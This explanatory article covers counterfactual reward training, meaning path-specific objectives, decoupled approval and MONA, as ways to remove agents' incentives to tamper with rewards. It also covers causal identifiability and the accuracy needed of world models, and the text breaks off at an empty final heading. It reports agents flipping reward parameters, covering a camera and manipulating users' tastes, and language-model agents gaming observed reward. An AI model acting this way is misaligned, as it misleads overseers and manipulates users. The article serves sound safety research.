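# The computational and estimation costs of counterfactual reward training

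## What is counterfactual reward training?

Counterfactual reward training is a family of methods for training AI agents on a reward computed for a hypothetical world in which some influence of the agent is absent. The influence might be over a user's opinions, a sensor, or the program that calculates the reward. If the reward ignores that influence, the agent has nothing to gain by using it. A recommender system trained this way would be rewarded for articles that suit the tastes its users would have had anyway, but not for nudging those tastes towards whatever is easiest to predict. Nobody observes the hypothetical world, so designers have to estimate what the reward there would be, which requires assumptions, data, computing time or human effort that ordinary training does not.

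These methods are variations on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, and the agent chooses an action using a rule called its *policy*, then receives a reward. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which consequences count. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return. An agent with γ at 0 is *myopic*, meaning that only the immediate reward counts.

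*Policy gradient* methods sample the policy's behaviour, estimate which small change to its parameters would raise the expected return, and make that change. *Model-based* methods first learn a world model, a simulator that predicts the results of actions, and use it to plan. Both rely on estimates, which can have *variance*, scatter between samples that shrinks with more data, or *bias*, a systematic error that more data doesn't remove. Reducing one often increases the other. *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019) explains that policy gradients over long horizons have such high variance that practitioners accept some bias by discounting future rewards they would ideally count in full.

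### Why tampering can pay

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as coming from outside. In a real system, a program computes the reward from sensor data, and people often correct the program with feedback. The program, the sensors and the people are all part of the world the agent acts on. Tampering means changing how the reward is produced instead of doing the intended task.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to a small grid. The agent walks about and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two reward parameters fix what each kind of object is worth:

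reward = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area)

The intended task is to gather diamonds, which corresponds to a diamond parameter of +1 and a rock parameter of −1, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the parameters. Each parameter also has its own tile, which flips the parameter between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The designers are relying on the agent to visit the user's tile and avoid the parameter tiles. An agent that is good at maximising its observed reward will instead set both parameters to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. A diamond and a rock there together earn 2 per step, whereas the intended parameters would give 0. The agent has learned successfully, but the reward it learned from no longer matches the task. In a companion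 example, the agent sticks pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens, which corrupts the input to the reward function but not the function itself.

Language models show related behaviour in similar toy settings. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text and compared the reward that models could observe with a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a tomato-watering task where an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. Training smaller open models on the observed reward widened the gap. The prompts withheld the goal, so some of this could be misunderstanding. When the researchers told one model to complete laps in a boat-racing task, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, out of a possible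 45 or so, which suggests that ambiguity explains only part of the failure there.

### The incentive as a path in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem, with nodes for the agent's actions, its rewards and the other variables, and arrows for causal influence. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, two routes lead from an action to the next reward:

- action → positions of rocks and diamonds → reward
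- action → reward parameters → reward

The user cares about the positions and wants the agent to earn its reward by influencing them. An agent that tampers gets reward by influencing the parameters instead.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of diagram to test for *instrumental control incentives*. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if it can gain reward by influencing that variable. A diagram with a single decision allows the incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea by imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts only through the variable and one that acts through everything else. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to the reward. In their example, a man deciding whether to run his sprinkler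 has an instrumental control incentive over the greenness of the grass. He has none over the weather, even if he would like to control it, because no path leads from the sprinkler to the weather.

A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path that is present shows only that one is possible, because an arrow means that one variable *can* depend on another. In the grid, the path to the parameters exists, but the agent would have no reason to touch them if its reward function already gave the maximum in every state. An incentive is also a property of the training objective, and a trained model may or may not have picked it up. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses whether it has. The paper defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimises for what it believes the grader rewards, and tests for one by instilling contrasting beliefs about the grader and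 checking whether behaviour changes.

### What would have happened otherwise

To keep the objective from rewarding tampering, a designer needs to know what reward an action would have brought if the reward parameters had not responded to it. This is a counterfactual question, the most demanding of three kinds that *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates. "What does a symptom tell us about a disease?" is a question about association, and records can answer it. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is about an intervention, and a randomised experiment can answer it, at least on average. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question about one person on one occasion, and nobody can go back and withhold the pill. Each kind requires strictly stronger assumptions or data than the one before, according to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025),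 and a counterfactual question requires a fully specified causal model, including its mechanisms. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if data or experiments suffice to compute it, given the stated causal assumptions.

Removing one causal route while keeping the others requires a more complicated counterfactual. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates this with a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Suppose the manufacturer can remove the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. The relevant quantity is the patient's recovery with the drug, but with aspirin at the level that same patient would have taken without the drug. This is a *path-specific effect*, the part of an effect that travels along chosen causal routes. It is also a *nested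 counterfactual*, because the treatment comes from one world and the aspirin level from another.

Fixing a single aspirin dose for everybody is easier to do in an experiment, but it measures a different effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no effect on this patient if aspirin is held at their untreated level, which is zero, but it does have an effect if everyone is given a fixed dose. Measuring the drug's effect at untreated aspirin levels directly would require testing the same patients both with and without the drug, and randomising people into two groups does not remove that requirement.

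Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the idea to agents. The agent's action takes the place of the drug, and what they call *delicate state* takes the place of the aspirin. Delicate state is a part of the world that is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation and for which it is hard to write a good reward. It could be a user's political beliefs or the physical implementation of the reward function. The agent trains on the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate state.

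In one of their examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path is worth 1. A short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could barge the person into the river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short path. If the reward is instead computed as though the person were still on the path, the short path is worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing by barging and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent will take the short path, because the calculation starts from where the person now is. The agent does not try to keep the delicate state (here, the person's position) constant, and may still disturb it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider the approach safe only where unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability. They compare a stable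 system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but not through fumbling.

### What value does the delicate state take?

Several separately developed proposals differ mainly in the value they give the delicate state when computing the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the value that the agent's own behaviour produces, which gives the agent an incentive to tamper with that state.

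In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores those futures with its current reward function. In the grid, if a plan includes flipping a parameter, the agent still scores the plan with the unflipped parameters, so the flip adds nothing to the score.

A *counterfactual reward function* is the reward function that the user would have given, according to a simulation, if the agent had followed a default policy. Designers choose a fixed behaviour they trust as the default policy, and the agent optimises the resulting reward function. For the grid, Everitt and colleagues suggest walking to the user and staying there.

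In *decoupled approval*, described by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, called the query action. Only that rating trains the policy. The rating is an *approval*, a judgement of how good the action is, including its consequences, made without waiting for the outcome. Suppose the action carried out presses a button that inflates all ratings. The inflated rating goes to whichever action was sampled as the query, so pressing the button gets no special credit. The delicate state that affects the query action's rating comes from an independent sample of the same policy.

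*Myopic training with foresighted approval* avoids the need to assign a value to later delicate states. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards each action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The objective leaves out all later rewards, so no path in the calculation runs through a later delicate state. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgement.

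Farquhar and colleagues, in their paper on path-specific objectives, rank three ways for designers to set the value by hand. They consider simulating a default policy the most principled, if the designer can simulate the whole system well enough. If not, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state normally drifts as a heuristic or, without such a rule, a record of the state's present value.

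Each of these choices needs a different mix of inputs, any of which can take a lot of computation or effort to obtain. *Causal assumptions* specify which variables exist and which can affect which. A *world model* simulates unobserved futures or alternative pasts. *Logged data* is used to train that model or to show how people have responded to the agent. *Repeated runs* are necessary wherever the simulated world is random, because a single run gives a poor estimate of the average. *Human judgement* replaces outcomes that the method excludes.

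| Method | Main causal assumption | World model and repeated runs | Logged data | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Yes, to predict the futures it scores | To train the world model | Whatever went into the present reward function |
| Counterfactual reward function | Users update the reward function by the same mechanism in both worlds | Yes, to simulate the default policy | On how users make their updates | The users' updates |
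| Decoupled approval | Tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally | No | None beyond the training itself | A rating of each query action |
| Myopic training with foresighted approval | Approval does not depend on the observed outcome | No | None beyond the training itself | A forecast of each action's usefulness |

The approval in the human column can take very different amounts of work to produce. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues allow it to come from a hand-written rule, a model trained on people's preferences, or another AI system. The most demanding sources they allow are a prediction market and an entire research project.

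## Can data reveal the counterfactual quantity at all?

Farquhar and colleagues, in their paper on path-specific objectives, define the agent's training target formally. Write U for the return, Z for the delicate state, *a* for the action under evaluation and ā for a default action. An ordinary agent chooses *a* to maximise

U(a, Z(a))

which is the return with the delicate state as *a* leaves it. The *path-specific objective* is instead

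U(a, Z(ā))

which is the return from *a* with the delicate state as it would have been under ā. The full definition also subtracts the return under ā, but that amount is the same for every *a* and doesn't affect the choice. The same chance events occur in both worlds, and later actions follow whatever policy the agent expects to use.

Like the quantity in Pearl's drug example, this quantity combines outcomes from two worlds, so no single run of the task contains both. A designer could try *a* many times and record how the rest of the world turns out, then try ā many times and record the delicate state, but the records would not show which result of *a* belongs with which delicate state under ā. If the reward depends on the two together, different pairings can give different answers.

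### The recanting witness

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out when experiments can supply such a quantity. Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their diagram, AZT can cause headaches, which patients treat with painkillers, and pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Survival depends on AZT, painkillers, pneumonia and antibiotics, but not on the headaches themselves.

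Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if painkiller use stayed at the level it would have had without AZT. They can find out by experiment because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. They measure how common headaches are without AZT, measure survival with AZT at each level of headache, and combine the two. Experiments can't settle the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The calculation needs a patient's pneumonia with AZT for the direct path and the same patient's pneumonia without AZT for the antibiotic path. The result therefore depends on how often each combination of the two occurs in the same patient, which nobody can observe.

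Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness* because, like a witness who changes their story, it would have to take one value along one path and a different value along another. Formally, it is a variable, other than the action, with an allowed path leading to it from the action and both an allowed path and a forbidden path leading from it to the outcome. If the diagram contains such a variable, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from every possible experiment on the variables in the diagram. If it contains none, experiments are enough, provided that the chance influences on different variables are independent. Farquhar and colleagues' restatement of the theorem appears to contain a stray "no" that reverses its meaning. The original wording agrees with the summary in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) and with Farquhar and colleagues'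 own use of the theorem.

Almost every task with more than one step has a recanting witness, a variable that lies on both an allowed and a forbidden path. In a recommender system, the article a user reads today is one. It affects whether they return tomorrow, which the agent is allowed to use to earn reward, and it also affects their tastes tomorrow, which are delicate. Removing the arrow from reading to tastes would not be enough, because the agent's next recommendation responds to today's reading and affects both the user's later visits and their tastes.

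One-step effects escape because only the action feeds both paths, and the designer sets the action. With independent chance influences, the path-specific value is then a sum over states s and delicate states z:

Σ P(s | a) × P(z | ā) × reward(s, z)

An experiment can measure each probability separately. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) finds the same limit for a related quantity, the part of an action's effect that travels through other agents' responses. In one of its examples, a clinician can override the treatments an AI system suggests. The paper uses the recanting-witness criterion to prove that this effect cannot be identified, even with experimental data, when the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

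### Two models with identical data

A small example shows how much can depend on the missing pairing. Whichever action the agent takes, a variable W comes out as a fair coin toss. The delicate state Z copies W, and the reward is 1 if W equals Z and 0 otherwise. Two causal models fit this description. Both contain a hidden coin that decides W, but they differ in how the action affects the result:

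| Hidden coin | Model I: W under *a* | Model I: W under ā | Model II: W under *a* | Model II: W under ā |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| Tails | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads |

Every experiment gives the same data in both models. Under either action, W is heads half the time, Z always matches W, and the reward is always 1. If an experimenter forces W to be heads, Z is heads too and the reward is 1. If the experimenter forces Z to be heads, W matches it half the time and the average reward is 0.5.

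The path-specific objective compares W under *a* with what Z would have copied from W under ā. These always match in model I, so the value of *a* is 1, and never match in model II, so the value is 0. If the designer assumes that the two worlds are independent, W and Z are separate coin tosses and the value is 0.5. Models in which the two tosses agree some of the time can produce any value between 0 and 1. If a rival action has a path-specific value of 0.7, the agent should prefer *a* in model I and the rival in model II, and no amount of data can determine which model is correct.

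### Assumptions that fill the gap

Causal researchers often assume *cross-world independence*, meaning that one variable's value in one world carries no information about a different variable in another world, beyond what the causal diagram implies. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, give the example of using a smoking-cessation trial to estimate the effect of smoking on heart attacks with its effect on blood pressure blocked. Researchers must assume that a person's heart-attack risk as a smoker, at a given blood pressure, is independent of the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which such an assumption is false and the estimate is wrong, but no experiment on the variables in the diagram could reveal the error. They also show that some of these effects match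 the results of a real experiment that manipulates extra variables added to the diagram, although they warn that the required interventions can be "quite a stretch".

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains that assuming independence between different variables is still too weak when there is a recanting witness. In the coin example, both models satisfy that assumption because each has only one source of chance, but they differ in how W in one world relates to W in the other. A designer has to assume something about that relationship too, and the simplest choice is to treat the two values of W as independent draws.

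A "recanting twin" is an independent random draw that replaces the witness on one of the paths, which makes the effect identifiable but changes its definition. Le, Tu and colleagues measured how far this can mislead by comparing the resulting effect with the true path-specific effect in 320 simulated settings (*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, 2026). The settings were grouped into four scenarios and designed so that effects could run in opposite directions for different individuals. Depending on the scenario, the two effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and gave different rankings of the causal paths in 15% to 56%. The error depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values in the two worlds, which no data reveal. In training, a wrong sign would make an action look better than the default when it is worse, or the reverse.

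The substitution is harmless in some cases. Le and colleagues prove that the two effects are equal if the outcome is a linear function of the witness and the later variable, with no interaction between them. The two effects also have the same sign if each path changes the outcome in the same direction for everybody. The coin example is far from linear, since the reward depends only on whether W and Z match.

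#### Replaying the random numbers

A simulator generates chance events from random numbers, which the designer can save. Running the program under ā and again under *a* with the same saved numbers gives a matched pair of worlds, so the quantity can be computed. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they describe the objective as identifiable in simulation. (Sharing random numbers also makes comparisons between actions less noisy.) However, the pairing depends on how the program is written, and two programs with identical probabilities can pair worlds differently.

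Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states. Under one action their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and under another they are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A program can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of these lengths, draw a random number and see which interval it falls in. If the original action led to state 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Replaying that number with the other action leads to state 3 if the program lists the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. A board game simulator defines the game, so the way it pairs the outcomes of the two actions is correct by definition. In a simulator fitted to data about people, the pairing is an arbitrary result of how the code was written, in addition to any errors in the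 probabilities.

#### Choosing a mechanism

Oberst and Sontag propose a more principled choice, the *Gumbel-max model*. For each possible outcome i with probability pᵢ, the model draws a noise value gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, which is fixed and bell-like. The outcome with the largest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ occurs. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst samples noise values consistent with what happened, substitutes the probabilities for the other action and finds which outcome now has the largest value.

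The Gumbel-max model has a property called *counterfactual stability*, which means that an outcome that did not occur can replace the one that did only if its probability rose by a larger factor. In the four-state example, the other action leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and lowers that of state 3, so state 3 cannot replace state 2. State 4 can, because its probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5. In the coin example, neither side's probability changes between actions, so the model gives the same W in both worlds and a path-specific value of 1, but the true value is 0 if the world follows model II. Oberst and Sontag state that data cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other that reproduces the same probabilities.

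It also can't correct a poor model of the world. Oberst and Sontag learned a model from 1,000 simulated sepsis patients while hiding the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. The counterfactual estimate, like the standard ones, rated a new treatment policy above the original, although the new policy was worse. The paired histories were more useful for finding the mistake. A reviewer could see that, for a patient who had died, the model predicted a quick discharge if doctors had stopped treatment, despite dangerously low glucose.

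Triantafyllou and colleagues use *noise monotonicity* instead. The analyst orders the possible outcomes and assumes that a higher noise value never produces an earlier outcome in that order. This assumption identifies the counterfactual, which counterfactual stability alone does not do. But a model with this property can reproduce any set of probabilities under any order, so the data cannot show which order is right. In a test with six agents moving through a small network, choosing a wrong order could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the correct order caused relatively small ones.

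#### Reporting a range

A designer can avoid choosing a mechanism by calculating the full range of values that the data allow. Robins and Richardson derive such bounds for direct effects without assuming cross-world independence, and find that the bounds can be quite informative. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the approach to multi-step decision problems. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) adds uncertainty about the transition probabilities. When these are not known exactly, most counterfactual probabilities become ranges even under the Gumbel-max assumption, although the observed transition keeps a probability of 1.

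Bounds avoid false precision, but they may be too wide to train on. The coin example gives a range from 0 to 1, which covers every possible reward. An agent would treat *a* as worthless if trained on the lower end and as perfect if trained on the upper end.

### Stand-ins for the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues don't try to recover the exact pairing. They replace Z(ā) with an estimate that the designer can produce, using one of the three options described earlier: a simulated default policy, an assumed rule for how the delicate state drifts, or its present value, frozen. In the coin example all three give 0.5, unless the simulation reuses the random numbers from the agent's own run. Each has its own bias as well:

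- **Simulated default policy.** The estimate inherits any error in the simulator. It also depends on the choice of policy, since a recommender that shows random articles and one that shows the most popular articles would leave users with different tastes.
- **Assumed drift rule.** This needs no simulation of the whole system, but the estimate is wrong whenever the delicate state would have moved differently. A rule that interests slowly strengthen would miss a user who gets bored.
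- **Frozen value.** This ignores all natural change, so the error tends to grow with the horizon. A system that froze a user's tastes in January would still be judging articles against them in December.

All three also require the designer to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when that state is something like a belief. They can create combinations that never occur naturally. In the coin example, W always equals Z unless somebody intervenes, but the calculation requires the reward for cases where they differ. A reward function written as a formula can provide that reward, whereas a model trained on ordinary data would have to extrapolate.

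Farquhar and colleagues accept that these estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that even an inaccurate estimate removes the instrumental control incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. Suppose the frozen profile lists sport as a user's main interest, but the user now prefers politics. The agent will recommend too much sport, but it gains nothing by changing the user's tastes, because its score is based on the frozen profile. The error therefore makes the recommendations worse without bringing back the incentive to manipulate. The estimate also must not depend on the agent's action indirectly. If the designer updated the profile using clicks on the recommendations being evaluated, the agent could raise its score by shifting those clicks.

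The reply is convincing about incentives, but the agent is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, so that accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of an unstable state, in which the content that a user finds most interesting, given their current views, might also radicalise them. An agent that aims only to show interesting articles would then radicalise the user without any incentive to do so. One bad case is enough to prove that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that one is stable. They suggest that stability is more plausible for things that are easy to isolate, such as the code of a reward function, or that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

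### The barging task

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in two environments. In the simpler one, the ice-cream task, the ordinary agent earned a return of 10 by barging, and the path-specific agent, trained with the person's position frozen, earned 1. The lower return is intended, since the observed reward leaves out the harm to the person. When the researchers rescored the same behaviour with a penalty of 11 for barging, which neither agent had trained on, the ordinary agent got −1 and the path-specific agent still got 1.

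They also made the path-specific agent take a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average return to 1.43, or 0.9 after the barging penalty. The task has no real estimation problem, because only the agent can move the person and the frozen value is exactly right.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses the same method in two small games in which one player can mislead another. The researchers remove the causal link from the sender's decision to the other player's, draw the other player's behaviour from a fixed distribution, and train the sender on the altered game. In a war game, the sender then gets only the reward that its decision earns directly, so it learns the honest policy. Here too, the researchers had access to the complete game.

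### The recommender simulation

The other test uses a simulated recommender system from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Users become more interested in topics they see, and users who get good recommendations visit more often. The recommenders learn through population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Each learner is trained only to predict the current click, but the replacement step can favour learners whose earlier recommendations made users more predictable.

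Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect in a simple game in which cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. Learners trained to maximise only the present reward did not cooperate, as intended, but adding population-based training often made them cooperate. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes led to cooperation even without population-based training. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although its discount factor was 0. Its current action was correlated with its previous one, so cooperation appeared to increase the immediate reward. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

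Their remedy was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a learner that improves its future surroundings benefits another learner instead of itself. This requires many parallel copies that don't affect one another. In the simple tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. It did not work well in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the copies diverging after the start, so that the swapped-in environment no longer resembles a counterfactual version of the current one. Learners also eventually return to the same copies, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

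Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with ten types of user, ten types of article and 2,000 steps, using 100 random seeds. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but treated users' loyalty to the service as something the agent could legitimately influence. The path-specific objective changed only the score that decides which recommenders survive selection. They tried a frozen copy of the initial preferences, a rule that makes each user's favourite topic slightly more attractive at each step, and a simulation of a policy that picks articles at random.

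All three reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the simulated policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it ended with more drift, apparently because constantly changing environments eventually made the recommenders more accurate. Preferences drifted under every method, even with completely random recommendations, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often and so speeds up the drift, whatever its incentives. The environment is unstable by Farquhar and colleagues' definition.

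Each version of the objective added less than 15% to the training time. The increase was small because the researchers had written the simulator and knew exactly how preferences responded to each article, so computing the alternative preferences took little extra arithmetic. The recommender was a network with a single layer of 100 units. The 15% doesn't include the time needed to build a simulator of real users, check it against data or run a large model through the alternative histories.

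## How accurate must a learned world model be?

Nobody has an exact simulator of real users, so a designer who wants to score an agent's possible futures or simulate a default policy would have to learn a world model from data. A learned model is slightly wrong at every step, and the errors build up over a long simulated history.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* bounds the difference between a policy's return in a model and its return in the real world. Its finite-horizon version uses the horizon H and the model's largest one-step prediction error, e. This error is measured in *total variation*, the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in the world. If a user has a 30% chance of returning tomorrow and the model predicts 31%, then e is at least 0.01. We assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model's rewards are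 correct.

To prove the lemma, we compare a run of the model with a run of the world from the same state and with the same policy, pairing their chance events so that the two runs agree as often as possible.

1. While both runs are in the same state, they separate at the next step with probability at most e.
2. After t steps, the probability that they have separated is at most t × e.
3. Runs that are still together earn the same reward, and the rewards of separated runs differ by at most 1. The expected reward after t steps is therefore wrong by at most t × e.
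4. The first reward needs no prediction and the last comes after H − 1 predictions, so the total error is at most e × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = e × H(H − 1)/2.

With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the return could be wrong by 4.95. If a good recommendation produces one extra click, with a reward of 1, the possible error is about five times the value of the action the designer is trying to judge.

Step 2 overcounts slightly, because runs that have already separated cannot separate again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct for this and get a limit of H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e, which is 4.79 in the example. They also show that no smaller limit is possible. In their worst case, the real world stays for ever in a state that pays 1, while the model has a probability e at each step of slipping into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. The tighter limit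 grows as follows:

| One-step error e | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 0.49 | 48 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 4.8 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 37 | 900 |

Keeping the error below 0.1 over 100 steps would require e to be about 0.00002. With e at 0.001, the simulated history could be at most 14 steps long. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers used short simulated runs, often of fewer than 10 steps, because of this kind of compounding.

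These are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel. An error that raises the score of every action equally does no harm, since training depends on differences between actions. But the lemma doesn't guarantee any cancellation, and if one simulated return is too high and another too low, the comparison between them can be wrong by twice the limit.

Errors in predicted rewards matter less than errors in predicted states, because a wrong reward at one step does not affect the next prediction. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates the two kinds of error for smooth, deterministic systems. Its bound multiplies the reward error by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or by 100 when γ is 0.99. The multiplier on the state error also depends on how quickly small differences between states grow. When γ is 0.99, the bound does not apply if these differences can grow by more than about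 1% per step.

### Why one-step accuracy is hard to get

Estimating a fair coin's probability of heads with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 tosses, and a standard error of 0.00002 takes 625 million. These figures are only a rough guide to the precision involved, because a neural network can share what it learns between similar states and so needs fewer observations of each one.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the usual training methods don't minimize the right quantity. In theory, a designer trains the model to give high probability to what happened. With enough data, this reduces the KL divergence, a measure of error, and total variation is at most √(KL/2). To guarantee e = 0.001 this way, the KL divergence would have to be at most 0.000002. In practice, many models predict a single next state,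 and training reduces its distance from the real one, such as the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. If the predicted image is always slightly off, its total variation from the real outcome is 1, the maximum, however similar the images look. Jiang cites evidence that models of raw pixels easily generate situations that the real system could never produce.

A small distance is good enough if similar states have similar values, as they do in some engineering control problems. This may not hold for delicate states. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, moving the agent by one tile barely changes the image, but it can flip a reward parameter and reverse the value of every rock.

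Another shortcut is to train the model to predict only rewards. Jiang gives an example in which this favours the wrong model. The real world moves at random to state A or state C. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives the reverse. A wrong model always moves to a state B, where both actions give 0.5. The reward-prediction loss compares the rewards in the data with those from the model's own random run, so the true model often samples A when the data came from C. The true model's average loss is therefore 0.5, while the wrong model's is 0.25. A policy that goes left in A and right in C earns a reward of 1 in the real world, but its value under the wrong model is 0.5. For counterfactual reward training, the designer also needs the delicate state itself, which a model of rewards alone need not represent.

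Model-free agents, which learn directly from experience, also suffer from compounding errors. Jiang notes that popular model-free methods often have a worse dependence on the horizon than methods that plan with a well-trained model. Model-free methods also can't be used here, because an agent cannot gather direct experience of a past that didn't happen.

### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

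The simulation lemma applies to a policy chosen without regard to the model's errors. Training instead searches for policies that score well in the model, and a policy can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward. Researchers call the second case *model exploitation*. Suppose 100 plans would each earn 50, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 55 on average. The problem gets worse with more optimisation, since a longer search finds larger errors.

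Lobel and Parr's argument also implies that the policy that looks best in the model can be worse than the truly best policy by at most twice the simulation lemma's limit, because the model may overrate the first policy and underrate the second. With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, the loss is at most 9.6.

Model exploitation can cause harm even when the objective gives the agent no incentive to tamper. In the ice-cream task, the path-specific objective requires estimating the value of the short path with the person still standing on it. A learned model may have no data on an agent walking into a person, so it would have to extrapolate. If it wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through, the short path appears to be worth 10 and the agent learns to walk at the person.

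A common defence is to keep the policy close to behaviour in the training data, where the model has been checked against reality. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, do this for Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play Minecraft inside a learned model of the game. They penalise actions that a policy trained to imitate human players would be unlikely to choose. However, the penalty also discourages good strategies that the players seldom used.

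### States missing from the data

A model's average error on its training data is a poor measure of its error in states that are rare in that data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the simulation lemma with an extra error term, which grows with the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data.

For counterfactual rewards, the policy under evaluation is often the default policy, while the logs usually come from a different one. A news site that has always personalised its pages has no record of users who saw random articles for six months. Suppose the states such users would reach make up 2% of the data, and the model's average error is 0.001. All of that error could fall in the 2%, which would make e 0.05 there. The tighter limit over 100 steps would then be 80 out of a possible 100.

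The most direct remedy is to run the default policy on some real users. The designer is assumed to trust that policy to be safe, but those users would get a worse service for the whole horizon. Logs from other sources may supply some of the missing data. Hafner and colleagues tested this with Minecraft, which has a main world and two others that look very different. A model trained only on videos of the main world did poorly when started in one of the others. They then trained on videos of all three worlds, but included the player's keystrokes only for the main world. On two measures of image accuracy in the other worlds, this achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that came from including all the keystrokes. By analogy, data on how people's tastes change elsewhere might help a recommender's model, even if the data do not include what any recommender did. But the Minecraft result depends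 on actions having similar effects in all three worlds, and designers would need to check that the same holds for users.

### Causes missing from the log

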